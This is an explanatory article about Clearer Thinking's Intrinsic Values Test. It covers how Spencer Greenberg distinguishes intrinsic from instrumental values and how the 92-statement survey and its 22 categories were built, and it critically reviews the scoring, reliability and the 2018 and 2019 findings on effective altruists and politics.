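# The Intrinsic Values Test: how Clearer Thinking asks people what they value for its own sake

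## What the test asks, and where it came from

The Intrinsic Values Test is a free online questionnaire about what people value for its own sake. It takes about 20 minutes. Respondents first learn the difference between intrinsic values, which a person would still care about if they led to nothing else, and instrumental values, which a person cares about only because of what they bring about. They then rate 92 candidate values, each worded as a state of affairs, such as "That I feel happy", and at the end they learn which matter most to them. Clearer Thinking, the organisation that makes the test, presents it as a fun quiz that also lets people compare their values with other people's. According to *Looking back on 2020 for Clearer Thinking* (Muir, 2020), respondents also learn what their values suggest about their philosophical outlook and politics, and how they compare with the US population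 at large.

Spencer Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking and ran the research that led to the test, has a doctorate in applied mathematics from New York University but works mostly on psychology. He also founded Spark Wave, a company that runs psychological studies and builds products to go with them. Clearer Thinking does its own studies and turns them into free interactive programs on subjects such as habits, sleep and decision-making. It had about 20 of these programs in 2018. By 2026 it had more than 80, with hundreds of thousands of users, according to its *Self-Help is Overwhelming. The 12 Levers Simplifies It*. The values test is one of these programs. Greenberg collects data with it, but he built it to help people think about their own lives.

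### Telling intrinsic from instrumental

One way to find an intrinsic value is to keep asking why you value something. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) illustrates this with an invented conversation in which Alex asks Jordan the reason for so many hours of violin practice. Jordan answers that playing expresses emotions that Jordan can't put into words. Jordan values that expression because it brings a deeper connection with the self and a cathartic release, and values those because they bring happiness and inner peace. When Alex asks why once more, Jordan has no further reason to give and says that happiness and inner peace are worth having for their own sake. In this example, only happiness and inner peace are intrinsic values, while the violin, the self-expression and the catharsis are instrumental.

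The method can miss intrinsic values because people asked "why?" can usually find a reason, even for things they would care about anyway. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, defines an intrinsic value as something we value for itself and "not merely for its consequences", so a person can value the same thing both ways. Jordan might care about self-expression for its own sake and also for the peace it brings, in which case Alex would miss an intrinsic value by moving on to the next question.

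So Greenberg recommends a different check: imagine the thing with all its effects removed and ask whether it still seems valuable. Money fails this check, since most people would say that notes are just paper if hyperinflation meant they bought nothing. In *Valuism*, Greenberg and Ace (2023) go further and imagine money that brings no power, prestige or good feelings and won't even burn for warmth. Pleasure still seems valuable without its effects. When someone has just had a wonderful experience, the experience itself was the point, so it makes no sense for a friend to ask what the point was, given that there were no party favours to take home.

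Food is harder to classify. Everyone values it, but Greenberg and Ace ask the reader to picture a pile of "food" that has no nutritional value, no pleasant taste or smell and no beauty, and that nobody else wants. Hardly anyone would value that pile, so food is an instrumental value. The example also shows how many separate benefits a person has to set aside to get a meaningful answer, and it is easy to miss one.

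Greenberg uses a huge pile of gold coins to show how someone can overlook one of a thing's uses. Someone wonders whether they value the pile intrinsically. They rule out spending it on a pirate ship or using it to make themselves king. The pile still seems valuable, so they conclude that they value it intrinsically. But they have been assuming, without noticing, that they could turn the gold into a statue of themselves, and the statue is what they care about. People can make the same mistake about more ordinary values. Greenberg and Ace describe a hypothetical Althea, who thinks she values freedom intrinsically until she notices that she wouldn't care about it if freer people were no happier. Their Brian thinks he values being married intrinsically, but later realises that he values loving and being loved, which the marriage only symbolises.

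The check seems better at ruling values out than at ruling them in. If a thing loses all its appeal once its effects are gone, it was probably instrumental. If some appeal remains, the person may have found an intrinsic value or may have overlooked a remaining effect, and the feeling alone doesn't show which. Greenberg acknowledged the difficulty in 2018, telling his audience that brains are "pretty noisy machines", that breakfast might affect the answer, and that anyone about to make a huge life decision based on it should wait until tomorrow.

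### What Greenberg means by "value"

Greenberg uses "value" in a psychological sense. Saying that someone values a thing states a fact about that person's brain and leaves open whether the thing is objectively good. He and Ace describe brains as having a basic operation that judges how valuable a state of the world is. It rates a loved one feeling happy as positive, a loved one being hurt as negative, and one more stone on a pile on some random mountain as zero. The judgements can be finely graded, as when one flavour of ice cream is slightly better than another. But the operation doesn't label values as intrinsic or instrumental, and the two feel the same at first, which is why Greenberg thinks people need thought experiments to sort them.

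In the 2018 talk, Greenberg considered other meanings of "value" by asking whether the ghosts in the video game Pac-Man value catching Pac-Man. They do if a "value" is just part of a good model of how something behaves. They might also if programmers had used machine learning to train them to get as close to Pac-Man as possible, since that goal would then be part of their utility function, the score they work to maximise. Greenberg prefers a sense in which having a value feels like something, and in that sense the ghosts have none. This choice does a lot to explain why he uses a questionnaire. He thinks of values as something people can notice in themselves, so he asks about them instead of watching what people do, and he accepts that people may be mistaken.

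Valuing is also different from wanting. Greenberg and Ace give the example of a devout nun who feels strong sexual desire but would think it bad to act on it. Wants can change quickly. A person may crave a cupcake, then read the calorie count and stop craving it, but people don't usually value something in the morning and disvalue it in the afternoon. Someone can value their own pleasure very much and still not want any at a friend's funeral. Liking can be confused with valuing too. Most people enjoy the sight of kittens playing with yarn, but Greenberg points out that they probably don't want to fill the universe with such kittens. They may value their own enjoyment of the scene, or the kittens' enjoyment.

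The most important distinction is between valuing something and being argued into thinking it good. Suppose a friend makes a strong case that destroying plants is bad. The listener finds no flaw and accepts the conclusion, but feels nothing when picturing plants being destroyed. In Greenberg and Ace's view, this person believes that destroying plants is bad but doesn't value plants. They allow that the belief may become a value over time, but Greenberg thinks the brain doesn't reorganise itself as soon as someone settles on "the one true value". He also thinks people who have studied some philosophy are especially likely to mistake the theory they accept for a description of what they care about.

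His terms can confuse readers who know the philosophical literature. G. E. Moore, the early twentieth-century British philosopher, called a thing intrinsically valuable if its value depends only on its internal properties. Something has final value if people value it as an end, for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain that philosophers traditionally saw no difference between the two, and that several later writers disagreed. One of these, Korsgaard (1983), argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that the contrast between final and instrumental goods is separate from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic ones. For example, a man may treasure his grandmother's ring for its own sake because of its history, but not care about an identical ring from a shop. His grandmother's ring then has final value for him, but not intrinsic value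 in Moore's sense. Greenberg and Ace say in a footnote that they mean final value, so the ring would count for the purposes of the test. Final value is also called "terminal value", a term that is common among rationalists, a loose community of people interested in reasoning better, and that appears in Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018).

### Why Greenberg thinks people should know their values

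Greenberg compares most of life to rowing a boat at sea. People concentrate on the oars and the waves, and only occasionally check where they are going by looking up at the lighthouse, which represents their intrinsic values. Greenberg and Ace think that habits, urges, imitation of other people and the pull of conventional careers usually influence what people do more than intrinsic values do.

His main worry is what he calls a value trap, which is anything a person pursues because they connect it with an intrinsic value, or because it used to serve one, but which doesn't deliver that value in the long run. In his example, a young man who really values autonomy associates having little money with having little autonomy, so he takes a well-paid job in finance. He works extremely hard for 30 years and then realises that he has given his autonomy away. Money and autonomy went together for him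 at the start, but at some point that stopped being true, and he carried on out of inertia.

Another of his characters wants to be a tenured professor and plans to get there through a master's degree, a doctorate and a postdoctoral job. If she ultimately values understanding the world, she could get most of that understanding by studying in her free time. Greenberg also thinks that knowing one's values can ease guilt, since people whose values differ from those of their parents or friends can see this as a difference rather than a personal failing. It may also make people more honest with themselves. He has heard people say that they do fun things so that they don't burn out, or cultivate friendships because friends help them improve the world, and he doesn't believe them. He theorizes that they have many intrinsic values but, because only one or two are respectable in their circle, they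 justify the others as serving those.

The remaining reasons concern larger choices. When two intrinsic values conflict, someone who can name them at least knows what the trade-off is. Greenberg also says that people who design an ideal world around one or two values tend to come up with a place that frightens them. He takes this as a sign that they have more values than they put into the design.

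These cases are imagined, and they persuade to the extent that a reader recognises someone in them. Clearer Thinking's 2023 post does cite research finding, for instance, that romantic partners often have similar values and that people find it easier to persevere with long-term goals connected to their deepest values. But the post notes that psychologists often don't separate intrinsic values from instrumental ones. Studies that don't separate them may support knowing one's values in general, but they can't show that sorting values into these two kinds, the distinctive part of Greenberg's method, adds anything.

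### From a survey to a book

The test grew out of an exploratory survey of 60 candidate values, which Greenberg ran and Clearer Thinking wrote up in 2018. In the write-up, Clearer Thinking warned that people find it very hard to judge their own intrinsic values and that the idea itself confuses many of them. Greenberg presented some of the results that year in San Francisco at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. He showed the audience a photograph of himself looking sad and said that measuring intrinsic values had made him feel that way.

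A larger study followed, with 321 Americans and the current list of 92 values. The team reported it on 23 May 2019 in Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* They also announced there that the test was "in the final stages" and promised it within weeks, but Muir's review of the year lists it among the programs that Clearer Thinking launched in 2020.

The Intrinsic Values Test was out by 11 November 2020, when Clearer Thinking released a companion program called *Are You Living Your Values?* Muir (2020), in *We're launching 15 new tools made by Clearer Thinking users*, describes how the program takes a person's seven most important intrinsic values and helps them consider whether their everyday actions fit. Gabriela Iwama, Victoria Amo and Falk Lieder built it with one of Clearer Thinking's small grants, which paid $395 for a finished program, plus smaller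 sums for the proposal and outline. Users can keep a weekly score and see whether their satisfaction with life improves.

On 29 March 2023, Greenberg published the first of five essays on Valuism, his name for a philosophy of life in which people work out what they intrinsically value and then look for effective ways to create more of it. People can use the test for the first step.

*The 12 Levers* (2026), Greenberg's book with the clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson, went on sale on 28 July 2026, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with him for release that day. Greenberg and Stevenson gathered nearly 500 techniques from 106 self-help books and 23 kinds of therapy, and found that all of them could be reduced to 12 strategies. The publisher promises that readers will learn to clarify their intrinsic values "to give your life direction". On a podcast about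 the book, Greenberg said that someone whose goal has no value to them will produce nothing of value, however long or efficiently they work, because "zero times anything is zero". The show notes for that episode, Existential Hope's *There's only 12 self help tools that actually work*, list the Intrinsic Values Test, which is still free, directly after the book.

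## How the statements, the rating scale and the categories were made

For each of 60 statements, participants in Greenberg's 2018 survey said that they didn't value the thing described, valued it but not intrinsically, or valued it intrinsically. They first read a brief introduction to the idea of intrinsic values. Greenberg also gave them a three-question quiz and asked them to define an intrinsic value in writing. According to Clearer Thinking's write-up, he kept the data only from people who got at least two questions right and whose definition seemed compatible with his own. That removed about 30% of the data.

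The written definition probably did much of the screening. Someone guessing at random would pass the quiz half the time if the questions were true-or-false, and about one time in six if each question had four options. A definition is harder to fake, though someone has to decide which definitions are good enough.

A person can also know what "intrinsic value" means and still be wrong about whether they would care about being admired if admiration brought them nothing. The screen removed a larger share of the people who weren't effective altruists, perhaps because effective altruists had met the idea before. The remaining comparison group was therefore probably more comfortable with philosophical distinctions than the one Greenberg started with. Clearer Thinking posted the anonymised answers online but left out the people who failed, so outsiders can't use that file to check how much the screen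 affected the results.

### A longer list and a finer scale

Greenberg and Ace describe the current test as having 92 statements, each rated from −1 to 5. A rating of −1 means "Not something I value", and 0 means that the person values the thing only because of what it causes. Ratings from 1 to 5 are for intrinsic values that are slightly important (1), moderately important (2), important (3), very important (4) or incredibly important (5).

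The first two answers from 2018 have become −1 and 0, and the third has become five separate ratings. The five ratings help people learn about themselves by distinguishing strong values from mild ones. Under the old format, someone who would give up nearly everything for their family's happiness and mildly likes the thought of new art coming into existence would have given the same answer for both.

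The new scale is also odd, because it combines whether a person values something, why they value it and how much. Money could be at the centre of someone's plans and still get a 0 if they don't value it intrinsically, which puts it below a value they call slightly important. Greenberg intends this, since he is asking about intrinsic value. But −1 and 0 both mean that the person doesn't value the thing intrinsically, even though they are as far apart on the scale as 4 and 5.

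Respondents also have no way to say they are against something. One statement is "That humanity worships god". An atheist who doesn't care whether other people worship would have to choose −1, and so would an atheist who thinks the world would be better if nobody did.

The wording also changed between the two versions. Several 2018 statements described an improvement on the present, such as "That I myself suffer less than I do normally". Clearer Thinking's 2019 list has "That I do not suffer much during my life", which someone who already suffers very little can endorse without wanting anything to change. The 2018 list had beautiful things continuing to exist, while the 2019 list has them continuing to come into existence, and someone might value one more than the other. The 2018 statement "That I avoid saying things that are false" covers honest mistakes, which the 2019 statement "That I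 am honest and don't lie" leaves out. Comparisons of similar-sounding values across the two surveys therefore need to account for the exact wording.

Some current statements are hard to judge by imagining the thing without its effects. One is about not giving in to "harmful temptation", but a temptation with no effects isn't harmful. Another, "That the way I behave is consistent with my values", depends on all the respondent's other values. A statement about free speech says that people "should be able to" speak their mind without risking arrest, which reads like a moral principle that a respondent could believe without valuing it in Greenberg's sense.

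### The 22 categories

Greenberg described how the categories were made in Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025), a July podcast episode in which he answered criticisms of his work. His team asked people to submit their intrinsic values and got, as he remembered it, thousands of submissions. The team sorted them, removed duplicates, looked at what other people had written about intrinsic values, and ended up with 22 categories. Each of the 92 statements belongs to only one category.

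In 2019, Clearer Thinking published the 49 statements that make up 12 of the categories.

| Category | Number of statements | What the statements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 10 | Honesty, courage, gratitude, patience, humility, self-control, avoiding waste, not harming others, living by one's values, humanity becoming more moral |
| Freedom | 6 | Agency, privacy, creative self-expression, free speech, choices about one's body, people everywhere pursuing what they choose |
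| Non-suffering | 6 | Little suffering for oneself, people one knows, people everywhere and animals; staying healthy; keeping hope |
| Happiness | 5 | Happiness for oneself, people one knows and people everywhere; inner peace for oneself and people everywhere |
| Spirituality | 4 | Keeping to one's religion, growing spiritually, humanity worshipping god, humanity avoiding what one's religion forbids |
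| Purity | 4 | No impure or degrading acts by oneself or by friends and family; no radical change to human nature; no radically new life forms |
| Diversity | 3 | Varied experiences in one's own life, distinct cultures, a range of people in workplaces, colleges and government |
| Learning | 3 | Learning new things, understanding reality better, not becoming less intelligent |
| Nature | 2 | Protecting the environment, species not going extinct early |
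| Beauty | 2 | Experiencing beauty, new beautiful things |
| Pleasure | 2 | Pleasure for oneself and for people one knows |
| Truth | 2 | True beliefs for oneself and for people everywhere |

The other 43 statements are in ten further categories, which Greenberg and Ace include in a diagram of all 22.

The team grouped the statements by meaning, and another team could reasonably have grouped them differently. Staying healthy counts as non-suffering, though many people want to be healthy for reasons that have little to do with pain. Someone who worries about biotechnology may strongly endorse the two purity statements about human nature and new life forms but not care whether their friends do anything degrading. The diversity category combines a wish for a varied life with a wish for representative workplaces. In its accounts of the sorting, Clearer Thinking doesn't mention having two people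 sort the submissions separately to see whether they agreed. It also doesn't mention checking whether respondents who rate one statement highly tend to rate the others in its category highly.

Still, the categories don't look idiosyncratic. The philosopher William Frankena made a long list of things that people have considered good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. It includes happiness, pleasure, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue and freedom, all of which closely match categories among the 12. Frankena listed health, self-expression and novelty separately, whereas Clearer Thinking placed them under non-suffering, freedom and diversity. His list has no entry for purity or the protection of nature. The overlap is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if Greenberg's team had worked only from the public's submissions.

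Clearer Thinking acknowledged how much a category's contents depend on its definition. Most of the spirituality statements concern organised religion, and the team thought that statements closer to new-age spirituality might have appealed to different people. The six freedom statements are about individual autonomy rather than laws, and none mentions property or taxes. Several readers were surprised that progressives rated freedom more highly than conservatives did, and the team advised them to read the statements. Wording may not fully explain these political differences, because even "That I maintain and grow my spirituality", which could fit almost any faith, appealed more to conservatives. But a low "freedom" score reflects only a respondent's answers to those six statements, and the respondent may care a great deal about some other kind of freedom.

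### Self, community and universal values

Greenberg also divides intrinsic values by whom they concern. In his 2018 talk, he described self values as being about oneself, and community values as being about people who are special to the person in some way, such as friends and family. Universal values, which concern neither, include abstract goods such as fairness as well as the welfare of strangers and animals.

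A value in the "self" category needn't be selfish. When Greenberg and Ace list Greenberg's own most important values, they put being kind and not harming others under "self", because these are about how he acts. They put his wish for less suffering among all conscious beings under "universal".

Greenberg is interested in universal values partly because they give strangers a reason to cooperate. For example, two people who will never meet can both work for equal treatment if each cares about it for its own sake. He suspects that some libertarians value autonomy for its own sake, while others value it mainly for its benefits.

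This division is separate from the 22 categories. The happiness category has statements of all three kinds, while the three learning statements are all about the respondent. By Greenberg's definitions, 27 of the 49 published statements are about the self, 18 are universal and only 4 are about the community (counting patience "with those around me" as a self value). The unpublished statements may make the overall split more even.

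The gaps matter most in small categories. The 2018 survey had statements about strangers and animals experiencing more pleasure, but the current pleasure category covers only the respondent and people they know. No statement in that category fits a person who cares about everyone's pleasure equally, so they would have to express this value through the statements about happiness and non-suffering.

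### Turning ratings into scores

Neither Clearer Thinking's articles on its studies nor *The Intrinsic Values Test*, the page where people start the quiz, explains how Clearer Thinking calculates category scores or puts together the final report. The simplest method would be a plain average of the ratings in each category. The figures below use that method only as an illustration.

| Category and ratings | Plain average | Statements rated as intrinsic values | Average strength of those |
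|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure: one 5, one −1 | 2.0 | 1 of 2 | 5 |
| Pleasure: two 2s | 2.0 | 2 of 2 | 2 |
| Virtue: one 5, nine 0s | 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 5 |
| Virtue: one 5, nine −1s | −0.4 | 1 of 10 | 5 |

The two people in the pleasure rows get the same score, but one has a single incredibly important value and the other has two moderate ones. A plain average doesn't separate how many of the things a person values intrinsically from how strongly they value them. In the virtue rows, both people have exactly one intrinsic value, and both consider it incredibly important. They differ only in whether they find the other nine things useful, but that difference puts one person's score below zero. Counting every −1 as a 0 would fix the problem in the virtue rows but not the one in the pleasure rows.

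A careless answer also distorts the score more in a category with fewer statements. Changing one answer by one point moves the average by 0.5 for pleasure, which has two statements, but by only 0.1 for virtue, which has ten. Psychologists describe this in terms of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a score depends less on chance in individual answers. If every pair of statements in a category correlates at *r*, the average of *k* statements has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Taking *r* as 0.3 purely for illustration, the reliability is 0.46 for two statements and 0.81 for ten. Virtue is a broad category, though, so its statements may correlate at less than 0.3.

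The companion program *Are You Living Your Values?* starts from a list of the user's top seven individual values, which avoids these averages. But a person who gives a 5 to twelve statements needs some other way to choose the seven, and if one of them is really an instrumental value, the user may spend weeks tracking the wrong thing. Iwama and colleagues note that some of the program's features require an email address.

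The argument for such a program is that people benefit from their values only if they act on them. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Using Values to Become Your Best Self*, an article for Clearer Thinking, cites research linking principled action to greater wellbeing and life satisfaction and less distress. But she uses "values" to mean personal principles about what is good and right, which may not be intrinsic values. Also, if a user's satisfaction and weekly score rise together, the user can't tell which caused the other, because people may find it easier to live by their values when life is going well.

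### How the design compares with older value surveys

Psychologists were measuring values long before Greenberg. Milton Rokeach, an American social psychologist, described the best-known early survey in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). Participants rank 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom and a world at peace, by their importance as guiding principles in life, then do the same for 18 "instrumental" values, such as being honest or courageous.

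Rokeach's terms look like Greenberg's but mean something different. Rokeach sorted values in advance into terminal values, which are desirable end-states, and instrumental values, which are desirable ways of behaving. He counted honesty as instrumental because it is a kind of conduct. Greenberg lets respondents decide, so someone who would want to be honest even if honesty led to nothing else should rate it as an intrinsic value.

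Ranking 18 values also makes people choose between them, whereas someone taking Greenberg's test can give every statement a 5. Rating 92 statements is easier than ranking them, and it lets people give equal scores to things they value equally, but it reveals less about what they would give up when two values conflict.

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist who built on Rokeach's work, published a survey in 1992 in which participants rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 to 7. A rating of −1 means "opposed to my values" and 0 means "not important", so the survey distinguishes people who oppose a value from people who consider it unimportant. Schwartz also recommends adjusting for each person's average rating across the whole survey, since some people give high marks to nearly everything. Without a similar adjustment, a generous rater on Greenberg's test could seem to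 care more than other people about all 22 categories.

Schwartz tested his grouping by looking at which values people rated similarly, using samples from 20 countries. He arranged ten broad types of value in a circle, with compatible ones such as power and achievement side by side and conflicting ones such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) on opposite sides. Some of his groups were also small, such as hedonism, which had two items in the 1992 survey, so Clearer Thinking isn't unusual in having such small categories. Unlike Clearer Thinking, Schwartz published evidence that his items belonged together.

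Schwartz also found that Rokeach's division into terminal and instrumental values made little difference to this structure. This doesn't necessarily count against Greenberg's distinction, because Schwartz distinguished the two kinds mostly by grammar, using nouns for ends and adjectives for conduct. He didn't ask people to imagine a value without its effects. People who do this honestly might produce a different pattern, and one way to test this would be to give the same people both surveys.

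### Whether people can report their own values

All these surveys depend on self-report. On the 2025 podcast, Greenberg's interviewer raised the criticism that Clearer Thinking relies on it too much. Greenberg agreed that people may lie when a question is embarrassing, click through without reading, or not know the answer. He added that bots may fill in paid surveys.

He relies on anonymity to discourage lying. In one anonymous survey, more than 20% of people admitted to having cheated on a romantic partner, which suggests that many will be honest about sensitive things. Where people tend to flatter themselves, his team treats the answers as evidence of how they see themselves. The team tries not to ask about things people can't report, such as subconscious processes. He thinks asking is the best method for some subjects, such as how happy people feel, which no device measures better than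 a set of questions does.

These replies answer the general criticism well, but they help less with intrinsic values. People who have cheated on a partner know that they have, whereas someone who rates freedom as an intrinsic value may be making the same mistake as Althea without meaning to deceive anyone. Greenberg himself said in his 2018 talk that after reading some philosophy he had thought all his universal values were about happiness and suffering, and that he later decided he had been "mis-modeling my own brain". If he had taken the test in those years, he would probably have given sincere answers that he now considers mistaken.

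Another listener objected that most of Clearer Thinking's work isn't peer reviewed. Greenberg replied that his team had recently published two papers in peer-reviewed journals, but that it does so mainly when it finds an academic collaborator, because the process takes so long. He rarely feels that peer review has improved his papers much. He added that reviewers are usually unpaid and don't reanalyse the data, and that his project Transparent Replications, which repeats studies from top psychology journals, often finds serious problems that reviewers missed.

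His team generally tests a new tool by asking about 40 randomly chosen Americans to try it and say what they liked and disliked. A group of regular users then does the same. This should catch confusing instructions and badly worded statements, but it wouldn't show whether people who rate truth a 5 value it more than those who rate it a 2, because testers can find a quiz clear and enjoyable even if its ratings are inaccurate.

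Peer review alone wouldn't settle that either. It would be more useful to know whether people give similar answers a month later, and whether their ratings predict anything, such as which of two imagined worlds they prefer or what they do with spare money. Clearer Thinking's articles on the test report no figures on either. Greenberg said on the podcast that his team has tested self-report on other subjects and found that it can predict some objective facts. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether ratings of these 92 statements can too.

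The 2018 survey provides the closest thing to a check on the method. The values that set effective altruists apart were all about increasing happiness or pleasure, or reducing suffering, which Greenberg called "somewhat validating for the technique". That pattern would be surprising if the answers were mostly noise. But effective altruists also know what their movement stands for, and they would have produced the same result if they had reported the philosophy they accept rather than what they value.

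## What the surveys found

Greenberg recruited people for his 2018 survey from his own Facebook wall, an effective altruism group on Facebook, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where he took only US workers. After the comprehension screen, he had 215 people. According to Clearer Thinking, 81 of them fully identified as effective altruists, 66 partially did and 68 didn't. More than two-thirds of the sample identified at least partly with a movement that very few Americans belong to, so averages over the whole sample are a poor guide to the public.

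### How common each value was

The 68 people who weren't effective altruists are a better guide. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How much should you change your beliefs based on new evidence?*, asked Greenberg what this group cared about most. Loving other people came first, with 82% reporting it as an intrinsic value, followed by feeling happy and continuing to care about other people (74% each), beautiful things continuing to exist (71%) and people they know feeling happy (69%). In his talk that year, Greenberg also reported that 63% valued being loved, 62% being trusted, 60% humans being kind to each other and 49% people suffering less.

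Greenberg and his team have published three different figures for "That I myself feel happy". Clearer Thinking gives 77% for all 215 people, while the talk gives 74% for a "US sample" and 80% for effective altruists. The figure for the 68 people who weren't effective altruists is also 74%, so they were probably the "US sample". The total would be 77% if 50 of those 68 people (74%), 65 of the 81 full effective altruists (80%) and 50 or 51 of the 66 partial ones agreed.

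Greenberg gave figures for both groups on four statements.

| Statement | Not effective altruists (68) | Effective altruists (81) |
|---|---|---|
| I feel happy | 74% | 80% |
| People I know feel happy | 69% | 84% |
| People I know get what they want | 44% | 40% |
| Humans have the freedom to pursue what they choose | 57% | 36% |

With groups this small, a gap has to be at least roughly 15 percentage points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The gap on freedom is clearly larger, and the gap on the happiness of people they know is about that size, but the other two could easily be due to chance.

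The beauty figure surprised Greenberg and made him wonder whether people had understood the question. Wiblin asked whether as many would have agreed if the statement had specified that nobody would ever see the beautiful things. Greenberg thought the number would probably fall, because people would second-guess themselves. But he knew two philosophically experienced people who insisted they valued beauty even on an alien world that no conscious being would ever see.

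If Greenberg is right about that drop, some of the 71% were probably thinking of the pleasure of looking at beautiful things. Other percentages may be too high for the same reason. For example, 42% of the effective altruists reported learning as an intrinsic value. Greenberg used to be tempted to treat learning as good in itself, but now thinks he values it only for its effects.

### Which values set groups apart

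Greenberg mainly used the survey to see how groups differ. For each of the 60 statements he ran a linear regression, which estimates how several characteristics relate to an answer when the others stay the same:

chance of reporting the value = *a* + *b*₁ × conservatism + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × gender + *b*₄ × effective altruism

He scored full identification with effective altruism as 1, partial as 0.5 and none as 0. He then rescaled all four characteristics to have the same spread, so he could compare the *b* coefficients. If *b*₁ were 0.10 for some value, then of two people with the same age, gender and degree of identification with effective altruism, one who was one standard deviation more conservative would be 10 percentage points more likely to report that value.

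Clearer Thinking then listed the seven values most associated with each end of each characteristic. These are the top three.

| Group | Values most associated with it |
|---|---|
| Conservatives | God being pleased with them; humanity worshipping god; punishment for those who do bad things |
| Liberals | Animals feeling happy; animals suffering less; protection of nature |
| Women | Humans being kind to each other; many different kinds of humans; freedom for humans to pursue what they choose |
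| Men | More pleasure for themselves; getting what they want; people they know getting what they want |
| Older people | Others continuing to care about them; humanity becoming more moral; people trusting them |
| Younger people | Longer lives for animals now alive; being admired; more pleasure for people they know |
| Effective altruists | More pleasure for strangers; more pleasure for animals; less suffering for strangers |
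| Everyone else | Loving other people; continuing to care about others; god being pleased with them |

The table lists the values that most distinguish each group, which aren't necessarily the ones it cares about most. Suppose that 90% of conservatives and 89% of liberals value their own happiness, while 30% of conservatives and 5% of liberals value humanity worshipping god. Conservatives would be three times as likely to value happiness as worship, but only worship would be on their list, because happiness hardly distinguishes them from liberals. In the real data, "That I myself feel happy" is in no group's top seven.

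Some of these results are probably flukes. Sixty regressions with four characteristics each produce 240 coefficients (the *b*s). Even if none of the characteristics were related to people's values, about 12 coefficients would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Ranking 60 coefficients would also produce a top seven and a bottom seven even if they were pure noise. Clearer Thinking's article gives only the order of the values, and the effect sizes are in a linked spreadsheet.

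A list is more trustworthy if its values have something in common. Three of the seven conservative values are about religion, three of the seven liberal values are about animal welfare, and all seven of the effective altruists' values are about happiness, pleasure or suffering. The younger people's list is more mixed. But a shared theme can still be misleading, because people tend to answer similar statements similarly. If the liberals in the sample happened to include a few more animal lovers than usual, all three animal statements would have risen together.

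Religion complicates the political comparison in particular. The item "That god is pleased with me" can hardly appeal to someone who doesn't believe in god. Religious Americans are more often conservative, and Greenberg didn't include religious belief among his four characteristics, so answers to this item may mostly reflect whether someone believes in god.

### Do the effective altruists validate the method?

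Greenberg took some reassurance from the effective altruist results. Psychologists often check a questionnaire by giving it to groups they already expect to differ. A questionnaire about intrinsic values would be badly flawed if it showed no difference between effective altruists and other people in their concern about strangers' suffering.

But the groups also differed in how they were recruited. Greenberg (2018) told an audience member that he had found his effective altruists on Facebook because there aren't many on Mechanical Turk. His comparison is largely between people who answered a Facebook post, many of them perhaps because they liked his work or the movement, and Americans doing paid tasks. The Facebook respondents could also live anywhere. Greenberg argued that Mechanical Turk workers are a better control group than one might think, because they resemble effective altruists in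 age and political leaning more than the general public does. That similarity helps less than it seems to, because his regressions already adjusted for age and politics, though not for education, nationality or an interest in philosophy. He could have reduced the problem by comparing effective altruists with other people from his Facebook wall, if there were enough of them.

The uneven screening adds another difference between the two groups. Clearer Thinking doesn't give their separate failure rates, but Greenberg must have started with roughly 307 people. If, for example, 20% of the full and partial effective altruists had failed, about 45% of the others must have failed. The 68 people in the comparison group would then be roughly the half who did best on a philosophical exercise.

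The seven values that effective altruists reported less often than other people are harder to explain. They include loving other people, being loved, being trusted and beautiful things continuing to exist. Effective altruists may care less about love, but it seems at least as likely that they apply the definition of an intrinsic value more strictly and count love as something they value because it makes people happy. Two people who love their families equally could then give different answers, because the survey would be measuring how they reason about love as well as how much they value it.

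Some of the effective altruists' answers suggest that they weren't just reciting their movement's aims. Besides learning, 44% reported believing true things as an intrinsic value, 36% human freedom and 33% humanity not engaging in immoral acts, all of which someone repeating the official philosophy would have left out. The 80% who valued their own happiness are weaker evidence, since everyone's happiness includes one's own. In 2023, Greenberg and Ace described truth-seeking as a strong second intrinsic value that helps make the effective altruism community unique. But in 2018, fewer than half of the effective altruists reported valuing true beliefs for their own sake, and truth wasn't among the seven values that most set them apart.

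### Values and politics in 2019

The 2019 study avoided some of these problems. Greenberg's team recruited 321 people in the US through Positly, his recruitment platform, and asked them to rate the 92 current statements and place themselves on a political scale from left to right. The team then correlated each of the 22 category scores with political position. A correlation (*r*) is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other. Clearer Thinking reported nine categories with notable correlations. The last column shows *r* squared, which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

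| Category | Higher among | *r* (size) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirituality | Conservatives | 0.49 | 24% |
| Diversity | Progressives | 0.38 | 14% |
| Freedom | Progressives | 0.34 | 12% |
| Nature | Progressives | 0.32 | 10% |
| Purity | Conservatives | 0.31 | 10% |
| Beauty | Progressives | 0.23 | 5% |
| Virtue | Conservatives | 0.20 | 4% |
| Learning | Progressives | 0.20 | 4% |
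| Pleasure | Progressives | 0.18 | 3% |

The spirituality correlation is large by the standards of survey research, but three-quarters of the variation in spirituality is unrelated to where people place themselves on the political scale. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 people in the more conservative half of the sample would also be in the more spiritual half, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. For virtue, the number would be 56. Guesses about a stranger's values based on their politics would often be wrong, and Clearer Thinking notes that individuals' values are far more heterodox than those of their political group as a whole.

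Chance is less of a worry than in 2018. With 321 people, a single correlation is significant at the 5% level if it reaches about 0.11. Testing 22 categories makes chance results more likely, and a standard correction (dividing the 5% by 22) raises the threshold to about 0.17, which all nine categories exceed. But the team also looked at age, gender, education and income. Correcting for all 110 correlations raises the threshold to about 0.19, so pleasure falls short and virtue and learning only just pass. The five largest correlations clearly exceed both thresholds.

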